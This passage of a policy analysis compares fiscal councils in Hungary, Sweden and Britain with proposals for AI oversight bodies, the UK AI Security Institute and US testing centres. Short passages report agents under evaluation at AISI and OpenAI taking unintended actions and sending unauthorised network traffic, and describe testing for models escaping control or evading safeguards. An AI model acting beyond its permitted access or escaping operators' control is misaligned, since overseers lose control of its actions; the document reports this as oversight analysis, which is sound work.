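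The council that replaced Kopits's had more power and less independence. Its unpaid, part-time chair sat with the governor of the central bank and the president of the State Audit Office, a post Fidesz had recently given to one of its own members of parliament. Yet parliament could not adopt a budget without the council's consent. In *Rule-based budgeting and the financial stability*, Kovács (2023), who served on the council for twelve years, describes this veto as unique in the EU. The veto could in theory bring down a government. The Orange Files' *The Budget Council* points out that Hungary's president may dissolve parliament if it has not passed a budget by 31 March, and that the council's members could outlast the majority that appointed them.

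The council's chair, Gábor Horváth, has said that the veto covers only whether a budget meets the formal debt rule. In July, *Újabb ütést vitt be a Tisza* (Tóbiás, 2026) reported that the government that had replaced Fidesz wanted to abolish the veto and give the council its own line in parliament's budget. This would remove the council's only formal power but might make its funding more secure. In September, Portfolio.hu's *Döntött a kormány* (2026) reported that a working group had until the end of November to propose reforms of the budget system, including the council's structure.

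### The United Kingdom

The coalition government that took office in Britain in May 2010 immediately set up a temporary OBR, which took over the official forecasts from the Treasury. Parliament established the OBR in law in 2011. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) describes its main protections: the OBR has a right to any government information it reasonably needs, and the committee, a cross-party group of MPs, must consent before the Treasury appoints or dismisses any of the OBR's three leaders. George Osborne, the chancellor (finance minister) who founded the OBR, said he wanted "absolutely no doubt" about its independence.

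The OBR's remit is narrower than the Swedish council's, because it may not comment on the merits of policies or examine alternatives. But it has a larger role in the budget because it produces the government's official fiscal forecasts, a responsibility shared only by the Belgian and Dutch planning bureaus. A British chancellor who does without the OBR therefore normally has no official forecast to present.

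On 23 September 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng, chancellor under the new prime minister Liz Truss, announced tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The cuts were worth about £45 billion a year and came on top of costly subsidies for energy bills. The OBR had offered to update its forecast in time, but Kwarteng did not ask it to. He called his statement a "Growth Plan" rather than a budget, so the law did not oblige him to publish a forecast with it.

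Investors sold British government bonds heavily. The yield on 30-year bonds, which is roughly the interest rate the government would pay to borrow for 30 years, rose from about 3.8% the day before the statement to about 5% on 28 September. The pound briefly fell to a record low of less than $1.04. Some pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England announced that it would buy bonds to stop the fall, and it had bought £19.3 billion worth when it finished on 14 October. Truss dismissed Kwarteng that day. His successor cancelled most of the tax cuts, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

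How much the missing forecast contributed is uncertain. The tax cuts were large, interest rates were rising around the world, and the pension funds' sales would have magnified any fall in prices. A forecast might have confirmed investors' fears. But without one, investors had no independent estimate of how much the government would have to borrow, and the government's decision not to ask for a forecast suggested that it had something to hide.

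A new Labour government responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. The Treasury must now request an OBR assessment before ministers announce measures worth more than 1% of GDP in any year, a threshold Kwarteng's tax cuts would have exceeded. If ministers go ahead without an assessment, the OBR must inform the Treasury Committee and produce one as soon as it can. Temporary emergency measures are exempt. The Act makes it much harder for a government to keep the OBR's figures from the public, though ministers can still cut taxes against the OBR's advice.

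In November 2025 the OBR damaged its own reputation. Markson (2025) reports in *Budget 2025* that on the 26th the OBR's analysis of that day's budget became accessible online just before midday, about half an hour before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was due to begin her speech. Journalists had guessed the document's address from those of earlier reports, the BBC (2025) explained; nobody had hacked the website. The OBR's own investigation called the error the worst failure in its 15-year history. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December, the day the investigation reported.

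The error made the OBR more dependent on the government. The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) explains that the OBR now publishes its most sensitive reports on the government's website, on the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre. The Treasury uploaded the March 2026 forecast on the OBR's behalf. This is more secure, but it gives the Treasury, whose plans the OBR assesses, a role in publishing the assessment.

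The Treasury was also slow to replace Hughes. At a hearing of the Treasury Committee (2026), an MP pointed out that recruitment had begun almost three months after the resignation. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate Jonathan Haskel, whom the committee approved in July 2026. The committee can block a candidate but cannot make the Treasury propose one, so a government could weaken the OBR by leaving a post empty. There is no sign that the Treasury intended this. The two remaining leaders, who ran the OBR in the meantime, said that nobody in government had pressed them to change their analysis.

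### Statute, money and reputation

A detailed statute is not enough to protect a fiscal council, as Hungary shows, and Sweden's council survived a serious threat without one. But a statute still makes an attack slower and more visible. Borg's government could reorder the Swedish council's tasks by changing an ordinance, while Orbán's needed a vote in parliament. The British government also cannot dismiss an OBR leader without the committee's consent, unless parliament changes the law.

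Cutting a council's budget is a convenient way to silence it, because the government can present the cut as ordinary thrift without disputing anything the council has published. Kopits notes that Canada's budget office also faced pressure on its funding after critical reports. A budget fixed for several years would protect a council from a minister's temporary anger. External reviewers recommended that the OBR know its budget at least three years ahead, and the government has agreed to hold it at its 2025–26 cash level for two more years, though inflation will reduce its value. A multi-year budget would not have saved Hungary's council, because the same parliament could have cancelled that budget.

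A council's reputation protects it only if ignoring the council harms the government. Borg faced a hostile press, and Truss faced pressure from investors. Orbán's government faced protests at home and abroad, and the extra interest investors demanded on Hungarian bonds rose again in 2010, but the government had a secure majority and went ahead.

A council's age may also matter. Kopits thinks a council has to prove its neutrality over at least two electoral cycles, and his own had less than two years. The OBR had worked with governments of both main parties by the time of its publishing error. In *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), the Treasury Committee still rejected calls for fundamental reform and urged politicians not to blame the OBR for hard choices.

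Three cases can disprove a claim that some protection always works, but they cannot show how often it does. They also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one protection. The Swedish government had no majority, while the Hungarian one had two thirds of the seats, and this difference may explain the outcomes better than the councils' design does. All three cases are well known because the conflict became public. A council that avoids criticising its government for fear of losing its budget would never provoke such a conflict, and would look to outsiders like one whose protections work.

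## Proposals for a fiscal council for AI

In June 2025 Policy Exchange, a London think tank, proposed an AI watchdog modelled on the OBR. In October 2026 the paper *Who Can Say No?* proposed an AI body that would work much like a fiscal council, although the paper drew its precedents from elsewhere. Policy Exchange's watchdog would examine the government, while the later paper's body would mainly examine AI companies.

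### The Office for Superintelligence

Policy Exchange published its proposal in *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (de Minckwitz, 2025). Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Ed de Minckwitz, a former Downing Street adviser, argues that the British state is poorly structured for the speed and scale of technological change, and that Britain could fall behind economically and geopolitically without reform.

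According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, the proposed Office for Superintelligence would mainly give public bodies expert guidance and audit how well the government had prepared for the technology. It would not audit the companies that build AI. The report proposing the office also calls for an AI minister in every department. These ministers would form a "superintelligence council" that writes rolling five-year and ten-year plans.

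William Hague, a former Conservative leader, wrote the foreword. The report's endorsers included Simon Case, a former cabinet secretary, Oliver Dowden, a former Conservative deputy prime minister, and the Labour MP Kanishka Narayan. Support from both main parties helps a watchdog that has to survive a change of government. De Minckwitz was once Dowden's chief of staff, according to Policy Exchange's biography *Ed de Minckwitz*, so Dowden's endorsement is less independent than the others.

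The proposed office resembles the OBR only loosely. The OBR checks the government's performance against its fiscal rules, as the Institute for Government's *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)* explains, but does not advise departments on how to run themselves. An office that advised a ministry on preparing for AI and then audited the preparations would partly be auditing its own advice. It might also have to write its own standard of preparedness to audit against, whereas the OBR can use the government's fiscal rules.

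Britain has since moved AI closer to the centre of government without creating an independent auditor of this kind. Narayan is now the AI minister and attends cabinet. In July 2026 the government announced an AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, who reports directly to the prime minister. The UK Government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* assigns the taskforce to direct AI strategy and spread AI through public services.

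The OBR could examine some of AI's effects itself. In August 2025 an MP asked the Treasury to commission an AI impact assessment from the OBR. The Treasury replied that the OBR decides what goes into its publications, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. This respects the OBR's independence, but it also means ministers will not make the OBR study AI if it chooses not to.

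### A body to judge developers' answers

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers, and those who fund, regulate and use their systems, to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can say no? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A small independent body would judge companies' answers. To pass, an answer must include a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested such a power can still pass by admitting it. "We have a robust process for pausing training" would fail. A better answer would name the executive who has been able to halt training since March, and say how many times she has done so and who observed the last test.

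The paper's term sheet, which it offers for discussion, would set up the body as follows.

| Term | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Judge answers against the four requirements and publish which ones pass, with reasons |
| What it is not | A regulator, an evaluator of models or a standards body; it would not certify safety |
| Form | An independent foundation or association, perhaps in Sweden, Switzerland or the Netherlands |
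| Members | Five to seven people, drawn from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI; nobody from a laboratory or fund under judgement |
| Tenure | Fixed three-year terms; only a majority of the other members can remove someone |
| Funding | A levy on participating laboratories and asset owners, with no more than 20% from any one of them and two years' money committed in advance |
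| Right of reply | The organisation sees the judgement first, and its response appears unchanged beside it |
| Timing | First judgements within eight weeks of the deadline for answers, then updates every six months |
| Closure | The body dissolves if no laboratory or fund has taken part after two years |

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite two precedents. One is the Trial of the Pyx, in which a jury of goldsmiths tests coins from Britain's Royal Mint. The other is Lagrådet, a council of senior Swedish judges that gives a public opinion on bills before parliament votes. Lagrådet is much like a fiscal council because the government can ignore its opinion but has to do so openly.

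Funding is the weakest part of the design. The 20% cap means the body needs at least five contributors. If it had exactly five and one withdrew, the other four would have to pay an average of 25% each, which exceeds the cap. The levy falls only on participants, so a company that disliked a judgement could leave and stop paying. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that voluntary arrangements will not bind the unwilling and that lasting oversight needs a law. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

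The proposed body would judge who controls a decision, not whether the decision is right, so a company could give excellent answers and still release a dangerous model. The body also would not forecast models' future capabilities. The evidence that fiscal councils make a difference is strongest for budget forecasts, so a body modeled more closely on them would need to do some forecasting.

### Matching the parts

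The main parts of the fiscal model all have rough counterparts in AI.

| Public finance | AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit bias | Underinvestment in safety | Competition between companies causes much of the AI problem |
| Fiscal rule | Safety framework | A company can rewrite its framework without a public vote |
| Budget forecast | Forecast of a model's capabilities and risks | AI has no official forecaster |
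| Budget | Decision to release a model | Executives decide, not a parliament |
| Comply or explain | Public reply to the council's findings | Few companies have a duty to reply |

A developer that cuts its safety work short releases its product sooner, and other people may bear much of the harm. Outsiders find such shortcuts as hard to see as excessive government borrowing. If exposing excessive borrowing discourages it, as Beetsma and Debrun's *Fiscal Councils* suggests, exposing safety shortcuts might discourage them too.

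Information is less effective against a race between developers, because each might know which shortcuts its rivals were taking and take them too for fear of falling behind. Fiscal councils have a milder version of this problem, since groups that compete for the same tax revenue don't stop when someone publishes the total.

A safety framework is a developer's published statement of the dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold. Developers write these rules themselves, just as governments often write their own fiscal rules. Willetts, in *Is it time to resist the rise of arms-length bodies?*, saw a real danger that the British government would break rules it had set only the previous July. A council can at least make it embarrassing to break a self-imposed rule or quietly relax it.

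Forecasts would change the most under a fiscal council for AI, because no public body now produces a forecast that a developer has to use. Government institutes already test some models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI rely entirely on tests by companies or by assessors they select.

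### One release, step by step

Suppose a developer's safety framework prohibits releasing a model that can break into a typical company network unaided in more than 20% of attempts, unless the developer first adds certain safeguards. Six weeks before a planned release, the developer gives the council the model and its own test result of 12%. It expects the figure to reach 15% within six months as users learn to get more out of the model.

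The council repeats the tests with more time and better tools and gets 16%. It forecasts 30% in six months, with a plausible range of 18% to 45%. The model therefore meets the limit on the day of release but will probably exceed it later, like a budget that meets its target this year and misses it in year three.

The council publishes its forecast, and the company has two weeks to reply. It can comply by adding the safeguards or delaying the release, or it can go ahead and explain why (for example, that it expects its monitoring to block most attacks). Governments under comply-or-explain duties have often given thin explanations. Rosenbacke and colleagues' four requirements would help by making the company name the executive who made the decision, say when the monitoring started, give the share of attacks it blocked in tests, and state whether anyone had tested shutting the model off.

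Six months after the company releases the model, the council measures again and gets 28%. One such result proves little, but if the company's forecasts were repeatedly too low, the public would have good reason to distrust the next one. Economists detect optimistic budget forecasts the same way.

The council could not have stopped the release at any point. An Office for Superintelligence would have had no authority over it either, but it could have used the 30% forecast to check whether hospitals and ministries were ready for more attacks.

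### Watching companies instead of governments

Fiscal councils examine governments, which owe the public an account of their finances and can pass laws that oblige their own ministries to share data. Most AI proposals instead concern companies, which have trade secrets to protect and can move work abroad. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers many American bills, executive actions and industry schemes for outside assessment. The best-known American designs for a new agency borrow from regulators. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that the industry and the administration will converge on something like FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, and Sunstein points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The designers of such agencies have good reason to prefer these models, since a regulator,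 unlike a fiscal council, can compel an unwilling company to cooperate.

Defenders of the fiscal model can reply that governments need watching too. Governments decide which AI systems to buy, how to regulate developers and how to prepare for attacks or job losses, and they have the usual reasons to put off costly preparations. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending. *I Want My OTA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) both propose reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technology until 1995. A revived office would resemble a fiscal council because it would inform a legislature without having power over policy.

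The fiscal model fits this task well, but a council that monitors only governments leaves oversight of new AI model releases to others. A law could partly address this by requiring developers to share their data with the council, which would then judge whether the government's response was adequate.

### Risk has no common unit

Because budgets are measured in money, a fiscal council can add the cost of a tax cut to the cost of a pension rise, express the total as a share of GDP and compare it with a limit. AI risks have no common unit, so an AI council could not add a model's success rate at hacking to the chance that it helps someone make a biological weapon.

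Interested parties can push an estimate down more easily when there is no agreed unit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants saw the appeal of an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They also noted that the climate panel works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. AI developers also have strong commercial reasons to prefer low estimates.

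Stating budgets in money makes them look more precise than they are, though. One witness told the Treasury Committee that it was a mistake to worry about £1 billion here or there when forecasts are so uncertain, and compared the Office for Budget Responsibility to a video referee who rules a striker offside by a toenail. Fiscal councils are useful despite this uncertainty, so an AI council might be useful despite similar uncertainty.

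This reply is only half right, because everyone can see when a forecast in pounds turns out wrong, however uncertain it was, which isn't true of a forecast of "moderate risk". An AI council would do better to forecast several measurable things separately, like the hacking rate in the example above, than to attempt a total. It could then say whether a model was likely to exceed a particular limit and leave politicians to weigh the risk against the benefits.

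### A warning that costs nothing to ignore

A government that ignores its fiscal council may lose votes or have to pay more to borrow. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), a Resolution Foundation submission to Parliament, cites evidence that fiscal councils reduce governments' borrowing costs, so a government that discredits its council risks losing that benefit. An AI company that ignores an oversight body may lose nothing. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), when a developer refuses to let Britain's AI Security Institute test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

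The earlier illustration of government borrowing can show how much this matters. Let b be the amount of safety work a company skips, g the gain from each unit skipped, c how quickly the company's own costs rise, and q the chance that the council exposes the shortcut. Exposure wiped out the government's whole gain, but if it removes only a share p of the company's gain, the company skips b = g(1 − pq)/c.

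With g = 2, c = 1 and q = 0.5, the company skips 1 unit if exposure removes the whole gain, but 1.8 units if exposure removes only a fifth of it. Even a council that exposed every shortcut would only reduce the 1.8 units to 1.6, so better tests cannot make up for a missing penalty.

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect the penalty to come from customers and investors. Hospitals and banks have to defend the decisions they make with AI, so they should prefer a supplier who can show who checked the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that this will happen only if buyers, insurers and owners insist on answers. Otherwise, the first company to answer does the extra work and gets nothing in return.

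Investors are the least promising of these groups. Bondholders pay attention to a fiscal council because they lose money if a government can't repay its debts. Shareholders in an AI company, however, may gain from an early release while other people suffer the harm. Insurers and business customers are more like bondholders, because they bear some of the loss when a system fails. But a customer has no more to lose from an engineered pandemic than anyone else, so the market penalty is likely to be weakest for the worst risks. For those risks, a law would have to attach consequences to the council's findings, which would make the council part of a system of regulation.

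A public list of companies that refuse to answer or give access would be much easier to introduce. Rosenbacke and colleagues include such a register in their term sheet. It would not punish anyone directly, but it would inform customers and politicians of refusals so that they could react.

### Models appear faster than budgets

Governments usually present one main budget a year, but leading developers release models so often that a council spending eight weeks on each would barely finish one before the next appeared.

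Fiscal councils are somewhat faster than this comparison implies. The OBR publishes a forecast about every six months, and the 2024 Act adds an assessment when ministers plan very large measures. An AI council could likewise examine only models that cross a capability threshold. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop suggested that institutions could also collect incident reports and data on how people use a model, and use them to trigger new reviews.

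A council can also focus on things that change more slowly than models, such as a company's safety framework or the list of people who can halt a release. Updates every six months are probably enough for those.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Neither number measures safety, since a long review can still be poor. But a widening gap between them would be a warning sign that companies were starting on new models before anyone had resolved the problems found in the old ones.

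Speed remains a serious problem for any council that assesses the models themselves. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. They had full access to the systems, so an outside council with less access would probably have taken longer.

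## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's team for testing the most capable AI models. It examines models before release and warns ministers about risks, which is some of what a fiscal council for AI would do. But Parliament never passed a law to create it, and developers let it test their models voluntarily.

### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. In November, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes it as the first state-sponsored body in the world to work on the safety of advanced AI.

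The government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, that it could not make effective AI policy until it understood the technology better. The document put both safety and security within the institute's scope. The institute planned to study models' effects on society as well as their dangerous capabilities.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, science secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. It would also work more closely with Britain's security agencies. The announcement, which ADS Group reprinted in *UK AI Security Institute established*, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle argued that the change would help the economy grow because people would adopt AI more readily if they trusted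 it.

A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias from the institute's work and risked neglecting harms it had promised to tackle through it. The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI, which carry security risks of their own.

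The institute kept some of the work usually called AI safety. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records an answer to parliament that October in which the government still listed risks from autonomous systems among the institute's subjects. AISI therefore studies whether a model could escape its operators' control or help someone build a weapon. The existing equality and data protection regulators have to deal with hiring tools that discriminate against some applicants.

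### Staff, money and leadership

AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Only the largest fiscal councils have as many staff. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a warning about the pace of AI development.

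Jade Leung, who helped set up AISI, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until September 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she then became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and she continues to advise the government on AI safety and security. These roles give AISI direct access to decision-makers, but they also mean that one of its leaders helps shape the policies that its findings might call into question.

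The government's recent funding announcements do not show what AISI itself costs. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the latest Budget provided £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. This money also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

### A tester without legal powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself on its website as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By September 2026 the AI minister at the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, was speaking for it. Because AISI has no statute of its own, ministers can reorganise it, change its remit or close it without a vote in parliament.

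AISI also has no legal power over developers. It cannot demand a model, make a company hand over records or stop a release. Computer Weekly reported that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also cannot require companies to get approval before they launch an AI product.

When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This approach makes sense for a tool that screens job applicants, since the employer knows how it uses the tool. It works less well for dangerous capabilities in a general-purpose model, because thousands of organisations may use the same model and few of them can test it.

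### How a test works

Before a test, AISI and the developer agree on which model AISI will receive, when, and what AISI must keep confidential. The developer can refuse, offer less time than AISI wants, or withhold some kinds of access.

The developer then gives AISI access to the model, ideally early enough to fix problems before release. Testers may ask for a version with weaker safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may still contain the answer. They also test the safeguards by trying to get round them.

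Many tests now run the model as an agent, meaning it carries out a task on its own using digital tools. The testers give it a goal, details of its environment and any rules it must follow, and may then leave it to work for hours. These tests have allowed AISI to track progress in hacking. Narayan (2026) told parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

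Such tests carry their own risks. In the summer of 2026, an agent that AISI was testing and had deliberately given internet access took actions its operators had not intended. After detecting the incident, AISI stopped all relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access, monitoring tests in real time and isolating agents more securely. Narayan said that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI deserves credit for reporting its own failure, but no law required it to do so.

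After a test, AISI privately tells the developer what it found and may suggest ways to reduce the risk. Only the developer can decide whether to make changes, delay the release or go ahead as planned.

Publication is the last step, and AISI does not have to publish every result. In 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, but published their findings about four weeks after the model came out. AISI has good reason to leave out some details, since a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. It must also respect its confidentiality agreement with the developer, and as part of the government it cannot count on being able to publish against ministers' wishes.

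Whether the public hears AISI's warnings can depend on the prime minister. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and he asked AISI to publish the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the letter's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems. Burnham wanted the public to hear this, but a prime minister who found the warning inconvenient could have kept the letter private.

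### The case for the voluntary design

The government did not need a new law to set up AISI, so it went from announcing a taskforce to launching an institute in about seven months. By contrast, Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by October 2026.

Good laws also achieve little without people who can apply them. In his speech, Narayan gave the example of Britain's early factory laws, which had little effect until the government created an inspectorate in 1833. The comparison supports hiring experts, but AISI has no equivalent to the powers Parliament gave the factory inspectors to enter mills and make binding rules.

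Defenders of the voluntary design can also point to companies' trust in AISI. A developer may be more willing to show an unreleased model to a tester who wants to help fix it than to an official who might impose a fine. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that a Meta executive praised AISI as "a global thought leader" in evidence to parliament. That is weak evidence that the design works, because a company has obvious reasons to like a tester with no power over it. Developers' willingness to share models before release is better evidence, but it shows only that they find cooperation worthwhile for now.

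The institute has also survived a change of government, which is an important test for a fiscal council. It kept its staff and its access to models, though ministers later changed its remit. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, publicly credited Sunak with creating it.

### The case against it

Developers can stop cooperating with AISI at any time. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release or learn about incidents. Without early access, AISI could test a model only after its release.

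AISI could also be cautious about what it publishes for fear of losing access to the next model, even if no company ever withdraws access. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this happens, since there is little public record of the private discussions.

The 2025 change of remit shows that AISI depends on ministers as well as companies. Kyle removed a category of harm from its work without a vote in parliament. A future minister could remove loss of control in the same way, for instance if the government wanted to attract investment from AI companies that disliked AISI's warnings. Sweden's fiscal council had a similar weakness, because the Swedish government could change the council's tasks, but it at least had to rewrite an ordinance to do so.

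No one is required to act on AISI's findings either, or even to explain why they have not, as a comply-or-explain duty would require. The business committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

These weaknesses are less serious while developers want AISI's help and ministers want its advice. They would matter most if a company were eager to release a model that AISI considered dangerous, which is also when the public would most need an independent tester.

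### The Joint Committee's proposal

In September 2026, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a regulator with strong powers, after receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), focuses on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, and covers many of the harms that AISI no longer studies.

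The committee found that British law mostly applies to the organisations that use AI systems, even though the developers are often better able to prevent harm. Its bill would place duties on everyone in the supply chain, with stricter rules for riskier systems. Some systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and others would be banned, including extremely powerful AI that could cause widespread harm or evade human control (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*).

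The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) contrasts AISI's voluntary arrangements with the powers of a single independent regulator. The regulator would monitor harms, take complaints, write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. It could also take systems off the market.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared this to the regulation of medicines, another industry whose products can do great good and great damage. Existing regulators told the committee that they would prefer a body to coordinate their work, because AI has so many uses. Their argument is reasonable for uses such as policing or recruitment, where they already know the sector. But coordination would not give any of them the right to test a new model or block its release.

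The business committee put more emphasis on frontier models in its report, published on 18 November. It identified ten gaps, including no statutory access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop deployment. It said that elected politicians, not testers, should decide how much risk society accepts. This partly answers the objection that independent experts are unaccountable, because AISI would supply evidence and a minister would answer to parliament for the decision.

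### The government's answer and the Manchester Compact

The government had two months to reply to the Joint Committee. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments. Narayan had already told the chair of the business committee in a September 2026 letter that he was considering the full range of possible interventions. The following month he promised to legislate "wherever necessary", which left open whether he thought an AI bill was necessary. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

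Rough explains that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 already lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by October. Because the power is aimed mainly at illegal content, it would be an awkward basis for a general duty to let AISI test models.

On 30 November Burnham set out an international plan instead. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under the compact, people would always be able to detect when an AI system was going wrong and intervene. Developers would tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts would check how developers managed those risks. The compact would also promote beneficial uses of AI and aim to keep the technology away from people who would misuse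 it.

Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside AI companies, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. When it announced the plan, the Prime Minister's Office promised to pass a cyber security bill but did not mention an AI bill.

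There is a reasonable argument for seeking an international agreement first. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so British law has limited reach over how those companies train them. Some Chinese developers also publish their models' weights (the files needed to run them), which no regulator can recall once people have downloaded them.

Britain could pass a law while it negotiates a G20 agreement. It already regulates foreign products sold to British customers and could require tests of AI models on the same basis. G20 agreements do not usually create legal duties, and this one would need support from the United States and China, so waiting for it could leave AISI without powers for years. Waiting also weakens Britain's negotiating position, because Burnham is asking other countries to accept independent checks that his own government has not made compulsory.

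### What a statute would change

A statute could give AISI more independence, more power or both. The Office for Budget Responsibility has a protected remit and a right to information but cannot block a budget. Parliament could give AISI a similar status without turning it into a regulator.

| | AISI now | What a statute could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Ministers can change it by announcement | Changes need a vote in parliament |
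| Leaders | The government chooses them | Fixed terms, with a parliamentary committee's consent |
| Access | Developers agree to each test | Developers must cooperate or face a penalty |
| Publication | No duty to publish each result | A public summary of every test, without dangerous details |
| Refusals | No duty to tell parliament | AISI reports every refusal |
| Findings | Developers may ignore them | Developers must reply in public, or a regulator can delay the release |

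A legal right to access is probably the most valuable of these changes, because AISI could then publish an unwelcome finding without fear of losing access to the next model. But it would not secure everything AISI now gets from willing companies. A developer could hand over a model on the last permitted day and not help testers bring out its full capabilities. The law would need to specify how early access must begin, what testers may see and who settles disputes, since vague rights to information have often failed fiscal councils.

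A power to stop releases would do more to prevent harm, but it might make companies more guarded with AISI's testers. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the power to a separate regulator and leaving AISI to test models. Companies would still have some reason to be guarded, because the regulator would use AISI's findings. But they would also have a reason to cooperate if the regulator could delay any model that AISI had not been able to test properly.

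Enforcement would remain difficult against a company with no staff or property in Britain. The regulator could bar its model from the British market, but then British businesses and public services couldn't use it, and people elsewhere could still use it to attack them.

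## The US federal testing centre and New York's oversight office

The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models that developers choose to share, but it cannot stop a release. New York State has given a financial regulator legal powers over AI developers, but no right to test their models.

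### One centre, three names

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing AI. Two days later, during the Bletchley Park summit, the department announced a safety institute within NIST to do much of this work. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its director in February 2024. Congress had not created the institute by law, so a commerce secretary could change it without congressional approval.

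The institute got access to models through agreements that NIST signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that NIST would receive each company's major new models both before and after release. The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out other leading developers.

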